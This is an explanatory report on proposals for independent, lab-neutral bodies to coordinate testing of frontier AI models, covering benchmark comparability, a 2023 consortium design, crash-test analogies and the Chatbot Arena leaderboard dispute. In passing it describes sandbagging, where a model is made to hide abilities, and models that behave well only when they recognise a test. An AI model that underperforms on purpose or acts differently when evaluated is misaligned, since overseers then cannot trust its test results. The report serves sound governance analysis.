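# Central, lab-neutral coordination of AI evaluation: the proposals and how they would be governed

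## What a central evaluation coordinator would do, and why one has been proposed

A central evaluation coordinator is a body that would organise the testing of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models across the companies that build them. The companies with the most capable models, often called frontier developers or labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They design and run most of the tests of their own models, and choose which results to publish. Outsiders also test the models, but the lab usually decides who they are and how much access they get. A coordinator would take over some of those decisions, and no lab would control it.

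Proposals of this kind multiplied in 2026. That September, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, surveyed them in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The survey covers audits of particular uses of AI, private verifiers who certify models, a single independent or semi-independent testing body, a government office that approves systems before release, and outside evaluators who work inside the labs. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) gives the usual motive, which is that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, but it describes the usual situation.

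### What evaluators test and what auditors check

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of testing whether a model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen. The test's developers first describe how the harm could come about and turn that description into questions a test can answer. They collect problems from specialists, sometimes with the help of classified data. Then they work out how to get the model's best performance, using careful prompts or extra software tools, because a weak attempt would lead them to underestimate the danger. This work measures capability. To test the safeguards, they try to get past the model's built-in refusals.

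Evaluations can also cover company practices, which outsiders have examined less than the models themselves. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. For example, a lab may run thousands of AI agents on its own systems, and an outsider cannot learn by querying the public model whether anyone monitors those agents or what permissions they hold.

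In an audit, outsiders use non-public information to check whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard. Suppose a lab has promised to delay any model that scores above a certain level on the pathogen test. An evaluator measures the score, while an auditor checks whether the lab ran the test as it said and kept its promise. The two overlap because audits can use evaluations as evidence, and the terms are used loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025) surveys a spectrum of approaches, and CDT now uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for them.

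Outside involvement does not by itself make a check independent. Frontier Model Forum (2025), published by the labs' own industry body, says developers may bring in third-party specialists when they lack expertise or are short of staff during a busy period of testing, which it calls supplementation. This is useful, but it is more like hiring extra staff than having the developer's work scrutinized. A company's own tests also have value. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report, notes that a company has better access to the relevant material and that self-assessments will often be the starting point for independent ones.

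### Scores that cannot be compared

The case for some common machinery is easiest to see in a test that has nothing secret about it. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 real software problems. A model has to write a repair for each one, and the score is the share of repairs that work. Labs routinely quoted this number when they released a model, and readers lined the numbers up as though they came from one examination. The conditions behind them were these:

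| Model | Tasks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | First-attempt score, averaged over 4 runs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off, 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | Reasoning on, 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, 5 runs |
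| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently all 500 | Command line, file tool and submission tool, 10 runs |

"Reasoning" here means that the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

Some of these differences matter more than others. Averaging over 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down, but leaving out tasks can shift it. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, it has solved 334. Its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it would have solved them all. That 4.6-point range could reverse the order of two close rivals, whether or not anyone meant the omission to help. Tools and reasoning can move a score even more. Part of any gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may come from a better model and part from switching reasoning on, and readers can't separate the two using only the published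 figures.

Mathematics scores have the same problem. On the AIME, an American school competition, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for its o1 model and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it was letting models use tools and seems to have dropped the voting. OpenAI did warn readers not to directly compare results with and without tools.

Inconsistent test conditions can have innocent explanations. The weeks before a launch are hectic, and a team may report fewer runs than it planned because of a technical fault. OpenAI has since concluded that SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of software skill, and has retired it. But the labs also rely on capability and safety tests, many of them internal, to decide whether a model is fit for release. If companies could not keep conditions consistent on a public test with fixed tasks, there is little reason to expect their private tests to be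 more comparable.

As one remedy, each lab could give an outside tester a near-final version of its model at least a week before launch. The tester would run it under standard conditions and publish the result on launch day. Some models work best with the tools their makers trained them on, so the tester could also run the lab's preferred set-up and publish both results. Someone would still have to confirm that the version the lab submitted matches the version it sells, which is hard to do.

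Labs could make their results comparable without a central body by agreeing on a shared method and each applying it. But such an agreement would not remove the conflict of interest. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that companies face this conflict when they develop, conduct or interpret tests of their own products, and that it is most troubling where the results inform government regulation. They also cite evidence of "sandbagging", in which someone prompts or trains a model to hide an ability or to hit a chosen score. A lab could follow the shared method exactly and still submit a model deliberately made to underperform.

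### Six functions

A coordinator could do as little as write a protocol or as much as run every test. It has six possible functions: setting standards, accrediting evaluators, assigning them to labs, arranging access, running tests and publishing results.

Setting standards means deciding what to test, how to test it, and what counts as an acceptable result. For a coding test, this mostly means specifying the tasks, the tools and the number of runs. Setting standards is much harder for dangerous capabilities. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to build, and that experts agree little on the key risks or how they might arise. A premature standard could commit the whole industry to a poor measure.

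Accreditation is formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent enough for the work, and it is meaningless without published criteria. Executive Order 14409, a US order, provides for classified benchmarking of AI models and for "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody can properly assess who qualifies as a trusted partner, because there are no established criteria.

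A central coordinator could decide which evaluator examines which lab, assigning evaluators by expertise or by rotation. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that when labs choose their own evaluators, an evaluator that depends on repeat business may produce favourable assessments to keep the customer. With central assignment, pleasing one lab would not secure the evaluator's next job.

Evaluators and labs have to negotiate access, because tests require different kinds of it and labs worry about leaks to competitors. Some tests need only the public version of a model. Others need a version without safeguards, or one that the tester can retrain. The ability to retrain is particularly important if the lab intends to release the model openly, since anyone who wants to misuse it will then be able to retrain it too. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest special research interfaces and having evaluators work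 on the company's own servers, and they list brokering between evaluators and labs among the services a public body could offer. Secrecy can also protect the evaluator, since a lab cannot tune its model to test prompts it cannot see. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

A coordinator might also run tests itself. The case for this is strongest when the work involves classified information, which private firms struggle to handle at scale. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overstating this, because much work on biological risk needs no security clearance, and public bodies tend to be slower and more risk-averse than private specialists.

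Publication involves deciding when to release a report and what to withhold, such as details that would help someone build a weapon. It also involves describing the test conditions, which readers need to know because a finding of "no dangerous behaviour" carries less weight if the evaluator had two days and only the public version of the model.

These functions also distinguish a coordinator from evaluators and regulators. An evaluator tests models and reports findings, while a coordinator sets the conditions under which evaluators work and might never test a model itself. A regulator has legal power to demand information, impose penalties and, in some systems, block a product. A coordinator has such power only if a legislature grants it some, for example by requiring labs to submit their models. Otherwise, labs take part voluntarily and can withdraw.

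The Federation of American Scientists objects that Executive Order 14409 places standard-setting and verification in the same hands, which concentrates authority and leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch mistakes. Any error in the standard would then carry over into the verification.

### Neutrality and its two dangers

A coordinator is lab-neutral if it does not depend on any lab for money, appointments, access to models or permission to publish. This definition is demanding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no frontier company own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on what they find. An evaluator could meet all these conditions while taking a flat fee from the lab and relying on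 the lab's goodwill for future access.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for money and, even without payment, for access and career prospects. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that are vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies whose products they assess. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer at four times his salary from the company he is evaluating, and who fears that a lukewarm report will lose him both the job and the next invitation. The example is satirical fiction, so it illustrates a possible pressure but does not show how often it occurs. Evaluators differ in how exposed they are. In the discussion around *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood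 Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, says that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence.

An overseer that gives in to pressures like these undergoes regulatory capture, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of whoever controls it. The standard warning comes from accounting. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law for frontier AI, recalls that Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services. Governments can capture an overseer as well as companies can, since a ministry that wants its national AI industry to prosper has reason to prefer findings that attract little attention.

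The other danger, which would remain even if everyone were honest, is that a central body would be a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure stops or corrupts the whole system. If the body wrote the only accepted test for biological risk and the test had a flaw, every lab would receive the same wrong answer, with no second opinion to expose it. If the body lost its budget, testing would stop everywhere at once. Using the same test everywhere makes scores comparable, but it also spreads any error in the test to every lab. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want labs to admit several evaluation organisations and to let them report where their conclusions differ.

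CDT lists eight factors it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Whether a coordinator would avoid these failures depends a good deal on the answers to five questions.

- Who pays? A levy on all labs, a government grant and a fee from the lab under test create different loyalties, even if the sum is the same.
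- Who appoints the people in charge? They decide which risks deserve a test at all.
- Who controls access to the models? If the lab can refuse or delay, it holds a veto over everything that follows.
- Who publishes? An evaluator that needs the lab's consent can find a serious problem and be unable to mention it.
- Who checks the evaluators? Somebody has to be able to discover that a test was flawed or a report too kind.

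### The objection that testing displaces regulation

Some campaigners against the risks of advanced AI have a more basic objection to evaluation itself. They argue that a test prevents harm only if somebody must act on a bad result. Evaluators' own plans tend to assume laws that compel such action. Without those laws, the campaigners say, testing achieves little and takes up money, talent and political attention that could have gone into passing them. They also argue that evaluation reverses the burden of proof. Leading scientists have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the campaigners think a company should have to show that its work is safe before it proceeds. Evaluation instead lets the company proceed until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators have conceded parts of this argument. The head of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has said in an interview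 that its work up to then had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without authority to raise an alarm.

New York City has come close to testing this argument. A 2021 law, Local Law 144, required employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only around 20 employers that had completed and published one. It attributed part of the failure to the law's design, which required employers to publish their results but not to stop using a biased tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) concluded that the law's problems make it impossible for researchers to know whether it reduces or increases hiring discrimination. Compliance may not be as low in frontier AI, where a regulator would have a handful of well-known companies to watch instead of thousands of employers, but an audit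 requirement would have the same weakness if companies had no duty to act on the results.

The best reply is that rules and tests depend on each other, and governments have begun to make the rules. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already specifies situations in which labs must obtain independent assessments. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which MINT describes as requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. Legislatures can more easily mandate a test that competent people already know how to perform. The history of medicines gives this some support. The United States began requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked before selling them only in 1962, after a public scandal and when it already had a working drug regulator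 to receive the proof.

This answers the claim that no law calls for evaluations. It is a weaker answer to the claim that evaluations crowd out stronger laws, because that depends on what the same people would otherwise have achieved, and neither side has good evidence about that. Not all of the new statutes fix the defect that made New York's fail, either. The duties that MINT reports in Illinois are to commission an audit and publish a summary of it, and a lab could do both and still release the model, even if the summary was damning.

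## The consortium of developers and evaluators proposed in 2023

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and thirteen colleagues, 2023) set out one of the earliest detailed designs for an evaluation coordinator, when outside testing of frontier models had barely begun. It proposed a consortium that both AI developers and outside evaluators would join. The consortium would act as an intermediary between labs, evaluators and governments, so that each group could deal with one organisation instead of many.

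### Three failures of coordination

In September 2023 the authors listed six outside organisations known to test frontier models for large-scale risks. They judged that only one, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had a strong record of objective work, and that the rest had close ties to the labs they examined. Outsiders had few formal ways to get access. OpenAI's access programme for researchers had an opaque admission process, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme, so evaluators with friends at a lab had an advantage. The authors feared that these evaluators would neglect some risks, such as AI concentrating economic and political power.

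They also thought that evaluators were allocating their effort badly. For example, half of them might study deception by AI models while nobody studied long-range planning. Some duplication is useful because results in a young science need independent replication, but nobody was deciding how much duplication there should be.

Adding evaluators could make a third problem worse. Suppose the law required a certificate from an accredited evaluator before a model's release. Labs would favour the least demanding evaluator, since its certificate would be just as valid, and stricter evaluators would lose business. Evaluators that rarely found problems would then have little reason to improve their methods, and would get worse at finding them. This race to the bottom was a prediction, since no such market existed in 2023, but it explains why the authors wanted a coordinator and not just more evaluators.

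### How the consortium would work

A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would classify the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the computing power used to train it. Evaluators would examine a frontier model throughout its training and try to provoke unforeseen dangerous behaviour. A fringe model would be of a size that evaluators already understood, and would face established tests that were equally strict. Whenever the frontier moved up, the previous generation's size would become fringe, and the scarcest experts would move on to the new models.

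The consortium would also accredit evaluators to test for particular risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would issue only a few certificates for each risk, so that evaluators competed to be rigorous, and fix the prices of tests so that every risk had an evaluator. Price-fixing raises antitrust problems in the United States, and the authors suggest only that "perhaps exceptions could be made". Each evaluator would write a report recommending that the consortium approve or reject the model. If an evaluator discovered a dangerous new ability, the consortium would warn the other labs and evaluators, coordinate a response such as a joint pause in training, and revise its standards. It would also advise regulators, who could require labs to use certified evaluators.

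The paper ends with six steps for setting all this up:

1. Collect feedback from researchers, think tanks and likely participants.
2. Study similar organisations.
3. Hold a workshop on the consortium's structure.
4. Assemble a new team to write a detailed plan.
5. Raise money for the plan.
6. Choose a board and executives, admit evaluators and begin work.

The proposal leaves open how the consortium would cover its running costs. Labs could pay evaluators, who would pass on part of the fee as dues. Governments could subsidise the consortium, but might then threaten to cut its budget. A third option follows CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states contribute according to national income but have one vote each. Large contributors there have sometimes tried to use their money to gain influence, mostly without success.

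### Can a body with labs as members be neutral?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that members without a conflict of interest could make decisions and write standards, while members with a real or perceived conflict would belong only passively. If this rule applied from the start, it would keep labs out of appointments and standard-setting. But they also expect the first standards to need consensus among stakeholders, which in their paper include the labs. A lab could therefore block a test it disliked while those first standards were being written.

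Central assignment and fixed prices make the consortium's dependence on the labs' money less of a problem, but the labs could still leave it short of funds by acting together, and a single lab could do so if it paid a large enough share. Access is a harder problem, because a lab that joined voluntarily could leave when a report went badly. The proposal's list of possible failures includes labs taking part only to steer the field towards their interests, and the consortium turning into a lobby group.

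Other organisations already scrutinise their own members. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits the aviation systems of its member states. But it has many members and could survive the loss of one, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of leading labs, and the departure of any of them would leave a large gap in the consortium.

A consortium with labs as members could therefore be lab-neutral only if membership gave them no vote, a fixed rule determined each lab's payment, and the law required labs to give access. Membership would then give labs little more than a right to be consulted.

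### A benchmarking consortium and a European taskforce

One of the fifteen authors, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, had already published a narrower plan in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023). He argued that regulators could not write good rules while the labs held nearly all the relevant information. His consortium would measure what models can do, track their effects on society and publish the results, but it would not license anyone. He expected this modest mandate to attract less political opposition than a new regulator would.

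Frazier modelled the consortium on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that crash-tests cars, and drew three lessons from it. The consortium would have to keep changing its tests, recruit experts whom the labs could pay more, and earn enough public confidence to contradict powerful companies. That confidence would require independent funding. He suggested that the money could come from insurers, if a market for AI insurance developed, from a trust endowed by the largest labs, or through the Federal Reserve, which would avoid annual votes in Congress. A trust would protect the consortium only while the endowment lasted. The plan's main weakness is that Frazier does not explain how the consortium would obtain information that a lab wanted to withhold.

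*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying on the law for that power. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risks, and the paper proposed a taskforce inside the institutions the Act created. The taskforce would update its standards about once a year. They would aim for results that are true under the test's own conditions, hold outside them, come out the same when someone repeats the test, and are easy for other organisations to reproduce on their own equipment. The paper judged that the results of Meta's safety tests of its Llama 3 model did not hold outside the test conditions, because Meta measured whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards by retraining it.

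The taskforce would also vet outside evaluators and audit tests run by the labs, those evaluators and the EU's own AI Office. Neither consortium proposal explains as clearly who would check the evaluators. Choosing which body would host the taskforce raises the membership problem again, because the Act's scientific panel excludes people from industry, while its advisory forum admits them and has a formal link to European standards bodies. Under either body, the taskforce would need labs to commit to providing documents and access, including to versions of models without safeguards. The authors warn that the taskforce could backfire by burdening evaluators with procedure or creating a false sense that someone was managing the risks.

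### What crash tests can teach

Writers on AI testing often point to crash tests as proof that a body without legal powers can change an industry. More than 100 insurers fund IIHS, one of the two best-known testers, each in proportion to its premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership* page. Its 2026 board consists of insurance executives, the heads of two insurance associations and the institute's president, with no carmakers (IIHS, 2026). Insurers pay for crashes, so they have a direct interest in safer cars.

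Euro NCAP is less insulated from carmakers. It says its backers are governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies. But whoever nominates a car pays for its test, and carmakers often nominate their own so that the result is published at launch. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), the sponsor normally chooses the laboratory too. This is close to an issuer-pays arrangement, in which a company chooses and pays the organisation that rates it.

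Several rules limit the damage. No make of car can go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row. Euro NCAP requires randomly selected production cars, and if inspectors find a prototype part, it repeats the test and applies stricter selection to the manufacturer's next two models. A carmaker that withholds data scores nothing for that part of the assessment if a Euro NCAP member is paying, and receives no rating if it is paying itself. It can't stall for long, because a member may take over sponsorship of a car still unrated six months after the first registrations. The payer controls neither the criteria nor the verdict, which suggests that an AI coordinator could take some money from labs if it had similar rules.

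Even IIHS lets carmakers submit video and sensor data from their own tests for certain ratings, mostly if they have a track record with the institute (*Verified manufacturer tests*, 2024). IIHS destroys the detailed data after deciding the rating, so nobody can later recheck its work.

Carmakers cooperate partly because refusing would achieve little. IIHS buys cars from dealers like any other customer, according to its *About our tests*. Buyers also read the ratings. In Euro NCAP's first round, in 1997, the Rover 100 earned one star out of four. Its sales collapsed and Rover withdrew it within six months, although several rivals with two stars survived, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. Manufacturers protested that four stars were impossible, but Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* notes that a Volvo earned them five months later. About 90% of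 new cars sold in Europe now have a rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*.

The same pressure leads carmakers to design for the test. In 2012 IIHS began crashing the front left corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes crash tests of the other front corner on seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. IIHS was partly responsible because, as its research chief told Just Auto, it had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly. It added a passenger-side test in 2017, and most cars now do well on both sides. IIHS had used a simpler defence in its roof-strength tests, where, according to Mays, testers picked the side at random.

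Designing for the test still made cars safer. IIHS analyzed 14 years of crashes and found that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. For the later driver-side test, the difference was only 12%, measured across all frontal crashes. Other differences between the cars or their drivers may explain some of these gaps. But a stronger frame protects people in a collision even if the manufacturer built it to get a good rating.

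### Where the comparison fails

An AI lab can raise a model's test score without improving the model. If test questions leak into the training data, the model may reproduce the answers but remain just as weak, or as dangerous, on new problems. Choosing questions at random helps with this if the coordinator keeps a large unpublished stock, but it does not help against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

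Access to AI models also differs from access to cars. A coordinator can buy an ordinary subscription to a released model, much as IIHS buys a car, but the lab can alter the model the next day. The most important tests come before release or need a version without safeguards, and the public can't buy access to either. Crash testers can wait until a car is on sale because an unsafe car harms people gradually, which gives regulators time to act. An AI model that helped someone make a pathogen might cause its worst harm before a rating appeared.

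Frazier acknowledges that car crashes are immediate and familiar, while harms from AI may develop over years and confuse even experts. AI testers therefore lack the feedback that IIHS gets from crash statistics. IIHS can compare its ratings with 14 years of crash data, but there is no similar record of AI-assisted pandemics for checking a biological risk score.

The market pressure may also be weaker. A car buyer who reads a crash rating is protecting his own family, but many of the gravest AI risks fall on people who never bought the product. The same problem may explain why, in the early European crash tests of 1997, no car scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians, who have no say in which car hits them. AI also lacks a large insurance market, so there is no obvious group of companies that bears the losses and would therefore pay for testing.

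### What existed by late 2026

Nobody had built the consortium by late 2026, though several organisations performed parts of its work. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, also dates from 2023. Its members fund and govern it, share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and publish guidance on testing. This work covers the consortium's warning function and some of its standard-setting. But the Forum reverses the proposed membership rule, because the companies with the conflict of interest hold the votes. It does not assign independent evaluators or issue comparable ratings of its members' models.

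MLCommons comes closer to a crash-test programme. It is a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and academics, best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests chatbots with thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. Software grades the answers, and each system receives one of five marks from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret. AILuminate therefore combines a common standard, central testing and a result that ordinary buyers can understand. However, it measures how a chatbot responds to users, not what the model could do without its safeguards or how a lab runs it internally. MLCommons also has AI developers among its members, so its neutrality is also in question.

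Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition research network, addresses the comparability problem with a shared file format and a public collection of results. Each entry can record the model, the settings, the scores and whether the developer ran the test itself. Readers can see which results are comparable, but a lab can still withhold its settings, and the format cannot show whether the settings it reports are true. Outside evaluators have also formed an association, the AI Evaluator Forum. None of these four organisations and projects can assign an evaluator to an unwilling lab or obtain an unreleased model without the lab's consent.

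## Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath: two shared tests and their ties to the labs

Two privately run tests became common ways to compare AI models, though neither had a charter to protect its neutrality. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote, and FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that its makers keep mostly secret. In 2025, critics complained that the organizations running both tests had given some labs undisclosed advantages.

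### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, presented the steady supply of new questions from visitors as a defence against test questions leaking into training data.

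The Arena ranks AI models using the Bradley-Terry method, a statistical technique from 1952, because counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The method gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. As *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, the published scale makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of about 10 to 1. A model should win about 64% of its contests against a model rated 100 points lower, and about 53% against one rated 20 points lower. The Arena still ranks one model above another when they are 20 points apart, although voters can barely distinguish them.

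The method can compare two models that were never matched directly, provided a chain of shared opponents connects them. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and that visitors keep asking roughly the same kinds of question.

LMSYS said that only gifts with "no strings attached" funded the site. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' paper, acknowledges support from Google and Microsoft, so at least one leading lab helped pay for a test that ranked its models.

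### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because they worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models appear in the ranking, though their co-authors came from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. They began to investigate after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

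Their best-known finding concerns unreleased models, which the Arena let developers test under code names and score privately. To find out who was doing this, the team collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. The team found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker.

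A developer could release only its best-scoring variant and leave the other scores unpublished. To see how much this might help, the team entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

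Each contest also sends a real user's prompt to the developers involved, and these prompts are useful for training. The team estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. There were several reasons for the imbalance:

- Developers with more private variants took part in more contests.
- The site showed some models far more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a startup.
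- A developer that ran its model on its own servers saw every prompt the model received. Developers whose models ran elsewhere could often request only 20% of the data.
- The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than closed ones.

Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at other languages but retired early would keep a score earned mostly on English prompts. In the team's simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through could change the order of the others.

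To measure the value of Arena data, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model with the same amount of training but different shares of that data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. They also tested each version on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
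|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. This suggests that the models learned what Arena visitors ask and like. Visitors also repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts word for word in January. But another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers in the experiment, so the result does not show how much the same training would raise a score among human voters.

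### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a lab enters several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Each measured score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about the amount of noise in Cohere's test. The lab publishes only the highest score. If it repeated this many times, the published score would average:

| Copies entered | Average published score |
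|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |

A rival with a better model, whose true score is 1210, would usually rank below the lab with 27 copies if it entered only once. This can happen without any faked votes, because each extra copy gives the lab another chance at a high score by luck.

Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best-scoring of ten variants would then average about 34 points above the typical one. Roughly four fifths of that lead would be real, meaning that voters do prefer the chosen variant, and one fifth would be luck. Scoring the chosen variant on new votes would remove the luck, but the lab would keep an advantage over competitors that could not try as many variants on the same voters.

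Singh and colleagues also ran simulations. In one place, their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Those figures can't describe the same set-up, since more variants should produce a larger gain. Their test with identical models is better evidence that the problem exists, though it gives little indication of how large Meta's advantage was.

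### The operators' reply and what they changed

The site's operators, who renamed it LMArena and later Arena, disputed much of this. Arena said the team had chosen the spread of scores in its simulation arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink to zero as more votes came in. In the example above, 50 copies would give a gain of 22 points, but a score based on 3,000 votes is less noisy than the example assumes. Arena is probably closer to the truth about the size of the effect.

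It was also right that the 112% gain came from ArenaHard, not human votes. Its reply about the identical models is weaker. It said that their margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But a lab can exploit that noise by entering the same model twice and publishing the higher score.

Other disputes were partly about definitions. Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%. Arena also denied that private testing was a secret policy, noting that it had published the rules in March 2024. Those rules described private tests of unreleased models but did not mention that a developer could test many variants at once. Arena promised to say so explicitly.

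It did this in its 2025 rules. LMArena also began a public list of retired models on 15 June 2025, and it has logged changes to its methods since that July. Its most useful reform applies to models that developers tested privately before release. Arena first promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck in private testing. But developers may still test multiple variants, and Arena still sends them those results privately. It has not adopted the study's two main recommendations, which were to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once,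 for example to three.

When Meta launched Llama 4, the version it had entered in the Arena was customised to appeal to voters and differed from the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review, and added the downloadable version to the site. Under the current rules, a developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference, but the rules do not describe how it would check for one.

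### Arena becomes a company

In spring 2025 the project became a company, LMArena, which promised to remain neutral. It raised $100 million that May. In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives labs and other businesses detailed analyses based on visitors' votes. LMArena raised another $150 million in January 2026 from investors including the University of California. By June the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

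Arena raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, as the lead investors. It names no lab as an investor, but both firms have backed companies whose models Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

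Arena's customers create a more direct conflict of interest. The analyst firm Sacra reports that customers pay according to the number of contests, votes and prompts they use. Arena therefore earns more when labs test more, which gives it a financial reason not to strictly limit the number of variants they can test. This is close to an issuer-pays arrangement. There is no evidence that payment has bought any lab a higher rank, and Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can repeat some of the calculations. But they cannot see the private tests, which caused the dispute.

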